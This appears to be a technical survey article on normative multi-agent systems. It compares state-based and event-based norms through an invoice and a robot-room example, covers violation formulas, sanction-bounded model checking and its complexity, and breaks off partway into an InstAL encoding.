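# State-based and event-based norms in multi-agent systems, and the compliance reasoning each requires

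## Norms about conditions and norms about acts

A multi-agent system consists of several programs or robots that act independently in a shared environment. Each agent pursues its own goals, so their combined actions may not achieve the system's purpose. Designers therefore give such systems norms, modelled on law and custom. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in the journal issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), survey the work on specifying and checking norms. They treat a norm as a standard of behaviour that specifies what agents should pursue or avoid, and they focus on norms that agents can break.

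Most such norms are obligations or prohibitions. An obligation requires something and a prohibition forbids something, and each can be rewritten as the other. For example, an obligation to keep a door shut is a prohibition on its being open. Something is permitted either because no norm forbids it or because a rule explicitly exempts it from a prohibition. An agent cannot violate a permission. Obligations usually have a deadline, the condition or event by which the agent must have complied. A prohibition's deadline is the point at which it lapses.

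Designers can enforce a norm by regimentation or by sanctions. Regimentation makes violation impossible, for instance by building the norm into the agent's decision procedure or by having the environment ignore or undo a forbidden action. With sanctions, the system lets the agent break the norm and then penalizes it, for example with a fine. Regimentation greatly reduces the agents' autonomy. Sanctions leave them free to decide, but work only if the system can observe the violation. For example, a system that fines cars for speeding needs a way to measure their speed.

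A state-based norm requires or forbids a condition, while an event-based norm requires or forbids an event, most often an agent's action. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) gives everyday examples of both from university life. "No food in laboratories" and "no more than four persons in a lift" are about conditions, however they came about. "No smoking" and "no opening of fire doors except in an emergency" are about acts. Criminal law also forbids some conditions, such as being in possession of certain drugs, although people often describe it as concerned only with acts.

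### States, transitions and runs

To say exactly what a norm demands, researchers usually model the system as a graph called a labelled transition system. Each node is a state of the whole system at one moment, described by the facts that hold in it. Each arrow is a transition from one state to the next, labelled with the event that caused it. An event is anything that happens and may change the state, and an action is an event that an agent performs. A fluent is a fact that events can make true or false. The system is written $M = (S, \{R_a : a \in L\}, V)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $L$ is the set of labels, $R_a$ is the set of pairs of states that event $a$ can connect, and $V$ maps each state to the facts that hold there.

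Take an invoice with a due date. Two fluents are enough: *settled* (the seller has the money) and *due* (the deadline has passed). They give four states. In $s_0$ neither holds, in $s_1$ the invoice is settled and the deadline is still ahead, in $s_2$ the deadline has passed with the invoice unsettled, and in $s_3$ both fluents hold. The arrows are:

```
s0 --buyer_sends--> s1    (the transfer clears)
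s0 --buyer_sends--> s0    (the transfer fails)
s0 --other_pays---> s1
s0 --deadline-----> s2
s1 --deadline-----> s3
```

To keep the picture small, we omit payments after the deadline, and the only arrow from each of $s_2$ and $s_3$ is a *wait* loop back to the same state. A run is a sequence of states that the system passes through, starting from the initial state, such as $s_0, s_1, s_3, s_3, \ldots$ A trace is a recorded sequence of events, such as *buyer_sends, deadline*, with or without the states in between.

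Two arrows lead from $s_0$ to $s_1$ under different labels, so a list of states does not show who paid. Two arrows leave $s_0$ under the label *buyer_sends*, so a list of events does not show whether the money arrived. The definition that Kulicki and colleagues use allows different actions to have the same outcome and one action to have several possible outcomes. Most disagreements between the two kinds of norm come from these two facts.

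### Two families of formalisms

Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use this division to sort design frameworks. They put OperA and MOISE+ in one group because both model a society of agents as an organisation. An OperA designer attaches norms to roles and specifies landmarks, which are states the organisation should reach on the way to its goals. MOISE+ describes an organisation by its structure, functions and norms, and the norms tie roles to sets of goals. The other group contains InstAL, ISLANDER and OCeAN, whose norms regulate what participants do. InstAL's norms concern events in an institution. ISLANDER is a graphical tool for specifying institutions in which agents interact by exchanging messages, and OCeAN is a general model for designing such institutions.

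The survey calls norms about conditions "high-level", because they state what the agents should establish, and norms about acts "low-level", because they state how. The labels fit the invoice example, since "settled by the due date" leaves the method open, but they fit prohibitions less well. For example, "Do not smoke" is about an act but hardly states how to achieve something.

The division also does not depend on how norms are enforced. ISLANDER regiments its norms, so that agents can never violate them, and according to the survey so does S-MOISE+, the software that runs MOISE+ specifications. Nor does the division depend on what triggers a norm. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), robots must not move into occupied offices. A state (the office is occupied) brings this norm into force, but the norm forbids an act. In *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of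 Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021), one event activates the norm and another serves as its deadline. Both norms are event-based because they regulate actions.

Also in 2013, De Vos, Balke and Satoh drew the same division in *Combining Event- and State-based Norms* and argued that complex systems need both kinds. Their statement is not independent of the survey's, since De Vos co-wrote both. They concede that a designer can sometimes express one kind in terms of the other, but must then make sure that the translation is adequate and has no unintended side effects. They also believe, but do not prove, that translation is not always possible for complex systems. They propose ESI, a model of institutions with both kinds of norm.

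More recent work still makes this choice separately for each norm. In *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021), one property of a norm is whether it regulates an agent's action or the state of the environment. Some norms need both. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a prohibition pairs a set of actions with a resulting condition, and an agent violates it only by bringing about that condition through one of those actions. Under one of the paper's examples, "Don't empty the apple orchard", an agent may pick apples as long as it doesn't take the last one.

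### An invoice and a room

Suppose the seller's contract contains either a state-based clause, "the invoice must be settled by the deadline", or an event-based clause, "the buyer must send payment by the deadline". The transition system above gives four cases.

| What happens | States up to the deadline | Events | Invoice must be settled | Buyer must send payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays | $s_0, s_1, s_3$ | buyer_sends, deadline | kept | kept |
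| A third party settles | $s_0, s_1, s_3$ | other_pays, deadline | kept | broken |
| The buyer's transfer never clears | $s_0, s_0, s_2$ | buyer_sends, deadline | broken | kept |
| Nobody pays | $s_0, s_2$ | deadline | broken | broken |

The first two rows have the same states, so any norm about states alone is either met in both or violated in both. Rows one and three have the same events, so the same is true of them for any norm about events alone.

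The two middle rows matter when a sanction depends on the verdict. Alechina, Dastani and Logan give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay the invoice plus 5 percent interest within 15 days. Under the event-based clause, a customer whose parent company has already paid the invoice would still owe interest, unless the contract adds that payment by anyone ends the duty. A customer who sent the money on time through a bank that lost it would owe interest under the state-based clause, despite having done everything the event-based clause requires.

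Whether the failed transfer complies depends on how the designer describes the event. It complies if "send payment" means instructing the bank. If "send payment" means getting the money into the seller's account, the failed transfer does not count as a payment, and row three becomes a violation of both clauses. This second description makes a condition on the resulting state part of the act. With such a description, an event-based norm can come close to a state-based one, but it still requires the buyer to be the one who pays.

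Prohibitions differ in the same way. "The robot must not be in the room" and "the robot must not enter the room" might both take effect at noon. A robot already inside at noon then breaks the ban on being there in every state from noon until it leaves. It does not break the ban on entering, however long it stays. If it goes out at one o'clock and comes back, it breaks both.

Now suppose the robot is outside at noon and someone carries it in. This breaks the state-based ban. Whether it breaks the event-based ban depends again on what "enter" means. It does not if "enter" names an action of the robot, but it does if "enter" covers any event that takes the robot from outside to inside. A designer who wants to keep the room empty will prefer the state-based rule, and one who wants to hold the robot to account for its choices has a reason to prefer the rule about its own action. With the state-based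 rule, the designer must also decide how to count violations, since a robot that stays in the room through ten states could incur one fine or ten.

### "Ought to be" and "ought to do"

Philosophers drew this contrast long before software agents existed, as the difference between what ought to be the case and what someone ought to do. Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, calls the first sense of "ought" evaluative and the second deliberative. His example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, job and health insurance and needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. As a matter of justice, Larry ought to win the lottery, but nobody advising him would say that winning it is what he ought to do. Unlike the evaluative "ought", the deliberative "ought" settles questions of advice, makes a person accountable for not acting, and applies only to what the person is able to do.

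Scholars disagree about whether there are two senses. On a view that Schroeder traces to Roderick Chisholm, Bernard Williams and Angelika Kratzer, "Jim ought to jam" means only that the proposition that Jim jams ought to be true. If so, norms about acts are a special case of norms about how things should be. Schroeder argues against this view and names von Wright, Castañeda, Geach and Horty as earlier dissenters. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) combines deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with a theory of agency to show that what an agent ought to do differs from what it ought to be the case that the agent does.

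If the robot is inside at noon, we can use the norm "the robot must not be in the room" to judge that state as bad, but the robot can't follow it as an instruction for noon itself because it is already there. A designer who wants the robot to leave should write a rule that requires leaving, or allow a minute's grace.

The philosophical distinction does not match the computational one, though. An event-based norm can concern an event that no agent performs, and a state-based norm can still be addressed to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* mention the reading "it is obligatory for Jones that", which is personal without saying that Jones must act. For example, a buyer can be answerable for an invoice that anyone may settle. The buyer is sanctioned if the money does not arrive, but has no grounds for complaint if a parent company sends it.

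### Where a violation shows

Alechina, Dastani and Logan divide norms into three groups, according to whether a violation can show in a state, in an action (a single transition), or only in behaviour (a path through the system). A rule that a car must have insurance belongs to the first group, and a rule that no more than three schoolchildren may enter a shop together belongs to the second. The third group contains norms that depend on the order in which things happen. The simplest way to specify one of these is to list the runs that violate it, if there are finitely many.

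Deadlines are the usual reason for needing the third group, as the invoice shows. The state-based clause is violated in one state, $s_2$, where the deadline has passed and the invoice is unsettled. A violation of the event-based clause cannot be identified from the final state or the final transition. Whether the transfer fails or nobody pays, the system takes the same last step, from $s_0$ to $s_2$ under the label *deadline*, but the buyer has kept the clause in the first case and broken it in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires checking earlier steps.

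A designer can work around this by adding a fluent *sent*, which starts to hold when the buyer sends payment and continues to hold. The state $s_0$ then splits into two, one in which the buyer has sent something and one in which the buyer has not, and $s_2$ splits likewise. The event-based clause becomes a condition on states, violated when *due* holds without *sent*. Some logics do something similar with a built-in atom *done(a, i)*, which is true when agent *i* has just performed action *a*. Adding the fluent enlarges the set of states, and the fluent is only as reliable as the rules that start and end it. De Vos and colleagues had this kind of burden in mind when they warned about translations.

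History can also matter for norms about conditions. Suppose the duty to settle begins only when the goods arrive. The same unsettled state may occur on one path where the goods have arrived and on another where they have not, so one has to inspect the path to tell whether the norm was in force. Conditional obligations with deadlines are state-based in content, since they require a condition on states. Alechina, Dastani and Logan nevertheless place them among the behaviour-based norms, because they classify norms by how much of a run one has to inspect to find a violation.

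### Choosing, judging and verifying

Agents, monitors and designers reason about compliance at different times and with different information. An agent decides what to do next. A monitor is the component that determines from its observations whether norms have been kept so far. Before the system runs, a designer works out what could go wrong.

The agent has to form a plan from its goals, its beliefs and the norms that bind it, though it need not always comply with those norms. A norm-aware agent weighs norms and sanctions against its goals and, as Alechina and colleagues describe it, will accept a sanction if meeting the obligation would put an important goal out of reach. Planning differs between the two families of norms. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) deals with action-based norms, where an obligation motivates the agent to execute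 one specific action and a prohibition inhibits one. The agent knows which action to schedule and has to fit it in before the deadline. A state-based obligation specifies a condition but no action, which gives the agent more freedom but requires more search. A buyer who must see the invoice settled, for example, can pay, borrow, or persuade the parent company to pay, and has to predict which of these will work.

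The monitor works with a record that is still growing. Alechina, Dastani and Logan adopt a standard three-verdict treatment from runtime verification (the checking of programs while they run). Given a finite record $r$, the norm is satisfied if every possible continuation of $r$ satisfies it, violated if no continuation does, and otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. Suppose the buyer's transfer has failed a week before the deadline. The event-based clause is already satisfied, since nothing later can undo the sending, but the verdict on the state-based clause is inconclusive, because someone may still pay. Monitoring the state-based clause requires access to the seller's account, while monitoring the event-based clause requires information about who instructed which bank. In the room example, a single picture from a camera aimed at the floor is enough to judge "must not be in the room",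 but it does not show whether the robot drove in, was there before noon, or had help.

The designer looks at the whole transition system and at all its runs. Some questions concern only the norms, such as whether two traffic rules could require a driver both to grant and to deny the right of way. Others concern the norms and the system together, such as whether any run can violate a norm, or whether the system will meet its objective if the designer enforces the norms. Model checking, an automatic search through the system's possible behaviour, can answer such questions. The state-based invoice clause becomes the formula $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{due} \to \mathit{settled})$, which means "at every point, if the deadline has passed, the invoice is settled". The formula fails in the system above because a run can reach $s_2$. It belongs to linear temporal logic, and a known method checks such formulas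 in time linear in the size of the system but exponential in the length of the formula. Short norms are therefore practical to check even in fairly large systems, while a formula with a long list of exceptions can take a long time.

A designer who finds a violating run may want to regiment the norm, which means making the violation impossible. Locking the door is enough for "must not enter the room". An unpaid invoice violates its norm when the deadline passes, and no one can stop the deadline from passing, so the designer would have to make payment automatic and reliable. For "must not be in the room", locking the door at noon is wrong if a robot is already inside, because the robot could not leave and the violation would be permanent.

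## Conditional norms with deadlines, judged on states

The simplest state-based norm marks certain states as violations, however the system reached them. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) presents a small programming language for such norms. A program in this language implements an "artefact", software that stands between the agents and their shared environment. It observes every external action, computes the action's effect and applies the norms. The agents need not know the norms and can be written in any language.

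The language separates brute facts, which describe the environment, from institutional facts, which describe its normative status. A counts-as rule derives an institutional fact, such as "a violation has occurred", from other facts. A sanction rule goes the other way and turns a violation into a brute fact, such as a fine. The paper's example is a railway station that does not check passengers at the entrance:

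```
at_platform, not ticket  =>  viol_1       (counts-as rule)
in_train, not ticket     =>  viol_⊥       (counts-as rule)
viol_1                   =>  fined_10     (sanction rule)
```

When a passenger acts, the artefact first updates the brute facts. It then applies the counts-as rules until they yield nothing new. If the result contains the reserved atom viol_⊥, the action cannot take place, which is how the language regiments a norm. Otherwise the artefact applies the sanction rules and adds any fines to the environment. A passenger without a ticket can therefore walk onto the platform and incur a 10-euro fine, but cannot board the train. Dastani and colleagues prove in a logic of programs that boarding is impossible. Entering and then boarding would put the passenger on the train without a ticket, so the second rule would derive viol_⊥, which an axiom makes a contradiction.

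After each action, the artefact discards the old institutional facts and computes new ones. If the passenger buys a ticket on the platform, viol_1 is absent from the next state, but the fine remains because it is a brute fact. Since the facts form a set, a passenger who spends ten states on the platform without a ticket gets the same single fact, fined_10, as one who spends one state there. Dastani and colleagues leave norms with deadlines to future work.

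Without memory, what the system detects depends heavily on when it checks. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, compare several schedules for a nearly identical language. The strictest schedules run the rules after every action. The loosest lets actions, counts-as rules and sanction rules run independently, so a supermarket customer can take a product without paying and return it before any rule runs. The paper adds a fairness condition that requires the system to eventually apply any rule that stays applicable. This does not catch the customer, because the rule stops being applicable once the product is back on the shelf.

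Checking after every action can also miss a violation. In another of their examples, a driver runs a red light, the automatic fine overdraws the driver's bank account, and the overdraft breaks a rule of the bank. The artefact applies the counts-as rules before it adds the fine, so it doesn't check the overdraft before the step ends. The remedy is to alternate between the counts-as rules and the rules that impose sanctions until nothing changes, but this process may never end.

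### A trigger, a deadline and a sanction

Many norms bind only after something has happened and only until a certain point. The usual state-based form for them goes back to Tinnemeier, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *Programming Normative Artifacts with Declarative Obligations and Prohibitions*. In 2013 Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, defined it in temporal logic. A conditional obligation and a conditional prohibition are the tuples

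$$(\mathit{cond},\, O(\varphi),\, d,\, \mathit{san}) \qquad (\mathit{cond},\, P(\varphi),\, d,\, \mathit{san})$$

where *cond* is the triggering condition, $\varphi$ is the required or forbidden condition, $d$ is the deadline, and *san* is an atom that becomes true when a violation occurs. The first three are Boolean combinations of facts about the environment, so no part of the tuple names an action. The tuple has no clock either. To write "within seven days of delivery", a designer needs a fluent that starts to hold seven days after the delivery.

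The invoice example needs two more fluents. Let *delivery* hold only in the state that results from the goods arriving, and let *collecting* hold while a debt collector has the claim. The buyer's norm is $(\mathit{delivery}, O(\mathit{settled}), \mathit{due}, \mathit{fine}_b)$, meaning that once the goods arrive, the invoice must be settled by the due date. The seller's norm is $(\mathit{delivery}, P(\mathit{collecting}), \mathit{due}, \mathit{fine}_s)$, meaning that once the goods arrive, no debt collector may have the claim until the due date.

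A norm is detached, and so begins to bind, in a state where its condition holds. It continues to bind after the condition lapses, so the buyer still owes the money the day after the delivery. A run obeys a detached obligation if it reaches a $\varphi$-state without first passing through a $d$-state, and violates it if the $d$-state comes first. It obeys a detached prohibition if a $d$-state comes first and violates it if a $\varphi$-state does. The norm stops binding in the state right after the run obeys or violates it, unless its condition detaches it again there. Alechina and colleagues call this annulment.

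The norm is also annulled after a violation, so a buyer who misses the due date incurs the fine and then owes nothing more under this norm. If the seller still wants the money, the designer has to add a second norm with the condition "due and not settled" and a later deadline.

In norms of this form, obliging a state is not equivalent to prohibiting its opposite. For example, $O(\mathit{shut})$ with a deadline of five o'clock requires only that the door be shut at some moment before five. To require that it stay shut until five, a designer has to write $P(\mathit{open})$ with the same deadline.

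### The violation formulas on a six-state run

Two temporal operators that look backwards are enough to define violation. $\mathbf{X}^{-1}\psi$ means that $\psi$ held in the previous state. $\chi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$, read "$\chi$ since $\psi$", means that $\psi$ held in some state up to now and $\chi$ has held in every state after that one, including the present one. A state violates the obligation if it satisfies

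$$d \wedge \neg\varphi \wedge \big(\mathbf{X}^{-1}\big[(\neg\varphi\wedge\neg d)\;\mathbf{S}\;(\mathit{cond}\wedge\neg\varphi\wedge\neg d)\big] \vee \mathit{cond}\big)$$

and it violates the prohibition if it satisfies

$$\varphi \wedge \neg d \wedge \big(\mathbf{X}^{-1}\big[(\neg\varphi\wedge\neg d)\;\mathbf{S}\;(\mathit{cond}\wedge\neg\varphi\wedge\neg d)\big] \vee \mathit{cond}\big).$$

The first formula means that the deadline has arrived, $\varphi$ does not hold, and the norm is in force. The norm is in force if its condition holds now, or if the condition held earlier and neither $\varphi$ nor $d$ has held between then and the previous state. The second formula ends the same way but starts with the forbidden condition holding before the deadline.

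These versions come from the 2018 survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. The 2013 paper omits $\mathbf{X}^{-1}$, which makes the "since" part refer to the violating state itself. Because $d$ or $\varphi$ holds in that state, the 2013 formulas, read literally, would detect a violation only if *cond* also held there, and would miss almost every late invoice.

The following run, in which the invoice is never settled, violates both invoice norms. "In force from before" means that the part of the formula under $\mathbf{X}^{-1}$ is true.

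| Position | Facts that hold | Obligation in force from before | Duty to settle | Prohibition in force from before | Ban on collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | not yet detached | no | not yet detached |
| 1 | delivery | no | detached | no | detached |
| 2 | none | yes | binding | yes | binding |
| 3 | collecting | yes | binding | yes | violated |
| 4 | collecting, due | yes | violated | no | annulled |
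| 5 | collecting, due | no | annulled | no | annulled |

At position 0 there has been no delivery, so neither norm is in force. At position 1 the goods arrive, which detaches both norms, but the invoice is not yet due and no collector is involved, so the first part of each formula is false. At position 2 *delivery* no longer holds, but the "since" part now keeps both norms in force.

At position 3 the seller has handed the claim to a collector. *Collecting* holds, *due* does not, and neither held at positions 1 and 2, so this state violates the prohibition but not the obligation. At position 4 the due date has passed with the invoice unsettled, and at positions 1 to 3 the invoice was unsettled and not yet due, so this state violates the obligation. The collector is still at work, but the prohibition has ended. At position 5 the invoice is still overdue and unsettled, but this state violates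 neither norm. *Due* already held at position 4, which makes the "since" part false there, and there has been no new delivery.

### Ties, reversals and repeated fines

If $\varphi$ and $d$ become true in the same state, neither formula yields a violation, because the obligation formula requires $\neg\varphi$ for a violation and the prohibition formula requires $\neg d$. A payment that clears in the state where the due date arrives is therefore on time, and a claim that reaches the collector in that state does not break the ban.

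Suppose instead that the buyer pays, reverses the payment two days later, and lets the due date pass. The run is *nothing, delivery, settled, nothing, nothing, due*. At the last position the invoice is due and unsettled, but *settled* held at position 2, so the "since" part is false and the buyer has complied. Reaching $\varphi$ once permanently discharges the obligation. The formula $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{due} \to \mathit{settled})$, the state-based invoice clause in plain temporal logic, fails on this run. A designer who wants that stricter reading can forbid the invoice from being due and unsettled with the norm $(\mathit{delivery}, P(\mathit{due}\wedge\neg\mathit{settled}), \mathit{closed}, \mathit{fine}_b)$, where *closed* becomes true when the seller closes the year's accounts.

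The outcome also depends on whether the condition is momentary or lasting. If *delivery* is replaced with *delivered*, which stays true forever once the goods have arrived, position 5 of the table violates the obligation again, since *cond* holds there, and so does every later state until someone settles. The single fine becomes something like a daily penalty. The buyer who reversed the payment also no longer avoids a violation, because *delivered* still holds at the due date.

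The same choice determines how many fines a robot incurs for spending ten states in a forbidden room. If the condition is *noon*, which holds in only one state, a robot inside at noon incurs one fine and can then stay, leave or come back without another. If the condition is *afternoon*, the robot incurs a fine for each state it spends inside, so the total depends on how finely the designer has divided time into states.

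A third possibility is the norm $(\mathit{afternoon}\wedge\neg\mathit{inside},\, P(\mathit{inside}),\, \mathit{evening},\, \mathit{fine})$, which is detached only while the robot is outside. The first state in which the robot is inside violates the norm, later states inside do not, and leaving the room detaches it again. The robot therefore incurs one fine per entry and none for already being inside at noon. These verdicts match those of the rule "the robot must not enter the room", but they depend only on facts about states. However, the robot also incurs a fine if someone else carries it in.

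### One bit of memory per norm

Compare two runs of the invoice system:

```
A:  nothing, delivery, nothing, nothing, due
B:  nothing, delivery, settled, nothing, due
```

They end in the same state, and even their last two states are the same. Run A violates the obligation at its last position and run B does not. No inspection of the final state, however detailed, can separate them, which is why Alechina and colleagues evaluate these norms on runs. All the same, very little of the run matters. If $m_i$ is the value of the "since" part at position $i$, it follows from the definition of $\mathbf{S}$ that

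$$m_i = \neg\varphi_i \wedge \neg d_i \wedge (\mathit{cond}_i \vee m_{i-1}), \qquad m_{-1} = \text{false}.$$

Position $i$ violates the obligation if $d_i \wedge \neg\varphi_i$ and $\mathit{cond}_i \vee m_{i-1}$ both hold, and it violates the prohibition if $\varphi_i \wedge \neg d_i$ holds together with the same disjunction. A monitor therefore has to carry one bit per norm from state to state, recording whether the norm has been detached with neither $\varphi$ nor $d$ having held since. It does not need to store when the goods arrived or what happened in between. Just before the due date, the bit is 1 in run A and 0 in run B. Violations do not depend on later states, so the monitor can report one in the state where it occurs, provided that it can tell the relevant states apart.

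A single bit cannot record two simultaneous obligations under the same norm. If a second delivery arrives while the first invoice is open, the bit is already 1 and stays 1. The buyer then has only one obligation, and a single state in which *settled* holds discharges it. Tracking both invoices requires two norms with separate fluents.

### Updating a system with norms

A designer usually wants to know how a set of norms will affect a system before putting them in force. Alechina and colleagues model the environment as a transition system $M$ that contains only physical facts, and they keep the norms separate from it. They argue that norms tend to change more often than the physically possible actions, that developers can maintain the two separately, and that it is easier to compare several sets of norms on the same environment. Adding a norm set $N$ to $M$ is a "normative update", which produces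 $M^N$.

Because verdicts depend on the path, the update first unfolds $M$ into a tree in which each node stands for one finite history. Runs A and B end in the same state of $M$ but at different nodes of the tree. The update then adds the atom *san* to every node at which the corresponding norm is violated, so it adds $\mathit{fine}_b$ to A's last node but not to B's. The atom $\mathit{san}_\bot$ marks regimented norms, and the update removes every run on which it appears. The definition assumes that at least one run remains.

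Replacing $\mathit{fine}_b$ with $\mathit{san}_\bot$ would remove all runs on which the buyer has the goods and the due date passes without payment. The mathematics includes no mechanism for preventing such runs in practice, for instance the run where the bank loses the buyer's transfer. A run on which the transfer keeps failing and the due date never arrives would remain, because an obligation whose deadline never comes is never violated.

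To reason about $M^N$, the paper adds limits on sanctions to CTL, a standard logic for describing the possible futures of a system, and calls the result CTLS ("CTL with Sanctions"). Its formulas have the form $E^{\le Z}\psi$, meaning that there is a path on which $\psi$ is true and whose sanctions stay within the bound $Z$. The bound is a multiset, a collection in which an element can occur several times. For example, $\{\mathit{san}_1, \mathit{san}_1, \infty * \mathit{san}_2\}$ allows at most two sanctions of the first kind, any number of the second and none of any other. If the bound is infinite for every sanction, CTLS is equivalent to ordinary CTL. The bound applies to the whole path, so an agent cannot stay within it by reaching its goal first and incurring the fine later.

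Alechina and colleagues single out two sorts of property. A liveness property is that something desirable remains achievable at an acceptable price. For the invoice, $E^{\le 0}F\,\mathit{settled}$ means that on some path the invoice gets settled and nobody ever incurs a sanction. A safety property is that nobody can reach something undesirable without paying more than a given amount. Here

$$\neg E^{\le 0}F(\mathit{due}\wedge\neg\mathit{settled})$$

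means that every path to an overdue, unsettled invoice contains at least one sanction. If every run begins with the delivery and payments are final, the buyer's norm guarantees this. If the buyer can reverse a payment, the formula is false, and the run that makes it false is the one on which the buyer pays, reverses the payment and waits. A designer who checks this formula would find the loophole before any buyer does.

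For systems of several agents, the paper adds an agent's name to each norm and uses a second logic, ATLS, whose formulas express what a group can achieve whatever the others do. The formula $\langle\langle \mathit{buyer}\rangle\rangle^{\le 0}F\,\mathit{settled}$ means that the buyer has a strategy guaranteed to get the invoice settled without a sanction. If the bank is an agent that may drop a transfer, and the buyer has no other way to pay, the formula is false, although the buyer and the bank together may have such a strategy. A designer can therefore use the logic to find norms that make an agent liable for an outcome it cannot secure alone. For a norm on a group, the paper assumes that someone has already divided the duty and the sanction among the members.

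### What the checking costs

Model checking a CTLS formula on a normative update is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. For ordinary CTL without norms, the survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives a running time proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula, so norms make model checking considerably harder.

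To show that polynomial memory is enough, Alechina and colleagues describe a procedure that evaluates the parts of the formula from smallest to largest. For a part of the form $E^{\le Z}\psi$, it guesses a run through the state being checked and verifies that, from that state on, the run makes $\psi$ true, stays within $Z$ and breaks no regimented norm. The guess has to include the run's past, since an obligation detached earlier can fall due later. By a classical theorem, the problem remains in PSPACE even though the procedure guesses.

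The hardness proof uses the norms as memory. It starts from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a formula such as $\exists p_1 \forall p_2\,(p_1 \vee p_2)$ is true, and turns the formula into a transition system with three stages. In the first, a run sets each variable to true or false by passing through one state per variable. In the second, it moves down through the formula's structure to a single variable or negated variable, say $p_1$. By then the current state no longer shows which value $p_1$ received. In the third, the run sets $p_1$ again and moves to a success state if the new value makes the chosen variable or negated variable true.

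Without norms, a run could give a variable a different value the second time the variable is set. Two prohibitions per variable prevent this. For $p_1$, one takes effect when the variable is set to true and forbids setting it to false until the success state, and the other does the same with true and false swapped. The quantified formula is then true exactly when a CTLS formula of matching shape is true. In the CTLS formula, $\exists$ and "or" become choices of some next step, $\forall$ and "and" become requirements on every next step, and a last clause requires a sanction-free way to succeed. The bits $m_i$ of the prohibitions hold the variables' values, so $n$ variables give $2^n$ combinations, although the transition system stays small. The difficulty comes from the same path-dependence that separates run A from run B.

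For practical use, the paper translates CTLS into an older temporal logic with past operators, for which algorithms exist. The resulting procedure takes time exponential in the size of the formula. Ties need care in an implementation, because the printed translation of "the obligation is violated" holds whenever there is a deadline with no $\varphi$ before it, even if $\varphi$ holds at the deadline itself. It would therefore count a payment that clears exactly at the deadline as late.

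### What the state has to record

A norm of this kind does not specify how to comply, and often does not specify who must act. The agent named in an ATLS norm bears the sanction, but the test for a violation refers only to $\mathit{cond}$, $\varphi$ and $d$.

A designer who cares who paid has to record the payer in the state with an extra fluent, such as *sent_by_buyer*. In the language of Dastani and colleagues, the designer adds this fluent to the listed effects of the buyer's act of sending money. This works, but it weakens the separation between norms and environment that motivated the normative update. The one bit that tracks whether a norm is in force is added and removed with the norm, whereas *sent_by_buyer* is part of the environment, and someone has to program it there before any norm can use it. If the system's legislator later decides that it matters which bank the buyer used,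 the environment has to change again.

The supermarket customer who takes a product without paying and later returns it is a similar case. The loose schedule misses the theft because the shelf looks the same afterwards. If taking an unpaid product started a fluent that only a check could end, the next check would detect the theft even if the product were back on the shelf.

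## InstAL: norms on events in an institution

If it matters who paid, a designer can write the norm about the act of paying instead of adding the payer to the state. InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, is built around norms of this kind. Owen Cliffe, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget developed it at the University of Bath to describe institutions, which are sets of rules that give actions a social meaning. Loan agreements and calls for tenders are both institutions in this sense. The definitions below come mainly from their 2007 paper, *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*.

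### One event counting as another

InstAL distinguishes exogenous events, which happen outside the institution, from institutional events, which occur only because the institution's rules derive them from other events. A message arriving or a bank moving money is an exogenous event. In an example from Cliffe and colleagues, shooting somebody is a physical event, while murder is an event that only a society's rules create. A violation event is an institutional event that marks a breach. Designers can define their own violation events, and every institutional action $e$ also has a built-in one, $\mathit{viol}(e)$, which occurs when $e$ occurs without permission.

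The state of the institution is a set of fluents. Domain fluents describe the subject matter, such as whether a loan exists. The other fluents describe the normative situation:

- $\mathit{pow}(e)$ means that the institutional event $e$ can take effect.
- $\mathit{perm}(e)$ means that $e$ can occur without a violation.
- $\mathit{obl}(e, d, v)$ means that event $e$ must occur before event $d$, and that the violation event $v$ occurs if $d$ comes first.

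InstAL has no fluent for prohibition. An event is forbidden whenever its permission is missing, so the designer has to list everything that agents may do. Under the state-based norms of the previous section, agents may do anything that no norm rules out.

Two relations connect events and fluents. The generation relation lists which institutional events occur together with a given event when the state meets a given condition. It captures what the philosopher John Searle called "counting as". For example, a wedding ceremony counts as a civil marriage if the couple have a licence. The consequence relation lists which fluents an event starts and ends. Submitting a paper to a conference, for instance, starts the organisers' permission to redistribute it.

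Given a state $S$ and one exogenous event $x$, the next state is computed as follows.

1. Begin with the set $\{x\}$. Add every institutional event that a generation rule derives from an event already in the set, provided that the rule's condition holds in $S$ and $S$ contains the power for the new event. Violation events need no power.
2. Add $\mathit{viol}(e)$ for every $e$ in the set that lacks permission in $S$. Add $v$ if $S$ contains $\mathit{obl}(e, d, v)$ and $d$ is in the set. Repeat both steps until nothing new appears.
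3. Apply the consequence rules to all the events in the set. Let $\mathit{INIT}$ be the fluents they start and $\mathit{TERM}$ the fluents they end. $\mathit{TERM}$ also includes every obligation whose required event or deadline has just occurred.

The next state is then

$$S' = (S \setminus \mathit{TERM}) \cup \mathit{INIT}.$$

Any fluent that no event touches persists. If the same step both ends and starts a fluent, the fluent holds afterwards.

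### The invoice as an institution

The earlier model of the invoice had a single event, *buyer_sends*, with two possible outcomes. InstAL does not allow this, because a state and an exogenous event determine exactly one next state. The encoding therefore needs one event for sending the money and another for its arrival in the seller's account.

```
institution invoice;
type Agent;                        % buyer, parent

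exogenous event deliver;           inst event bill;
exogenous event send(Agent);       inst event pay(Agent);
exogenous event credit;            inst event settle;
exogenous event handover;          inst event assign;
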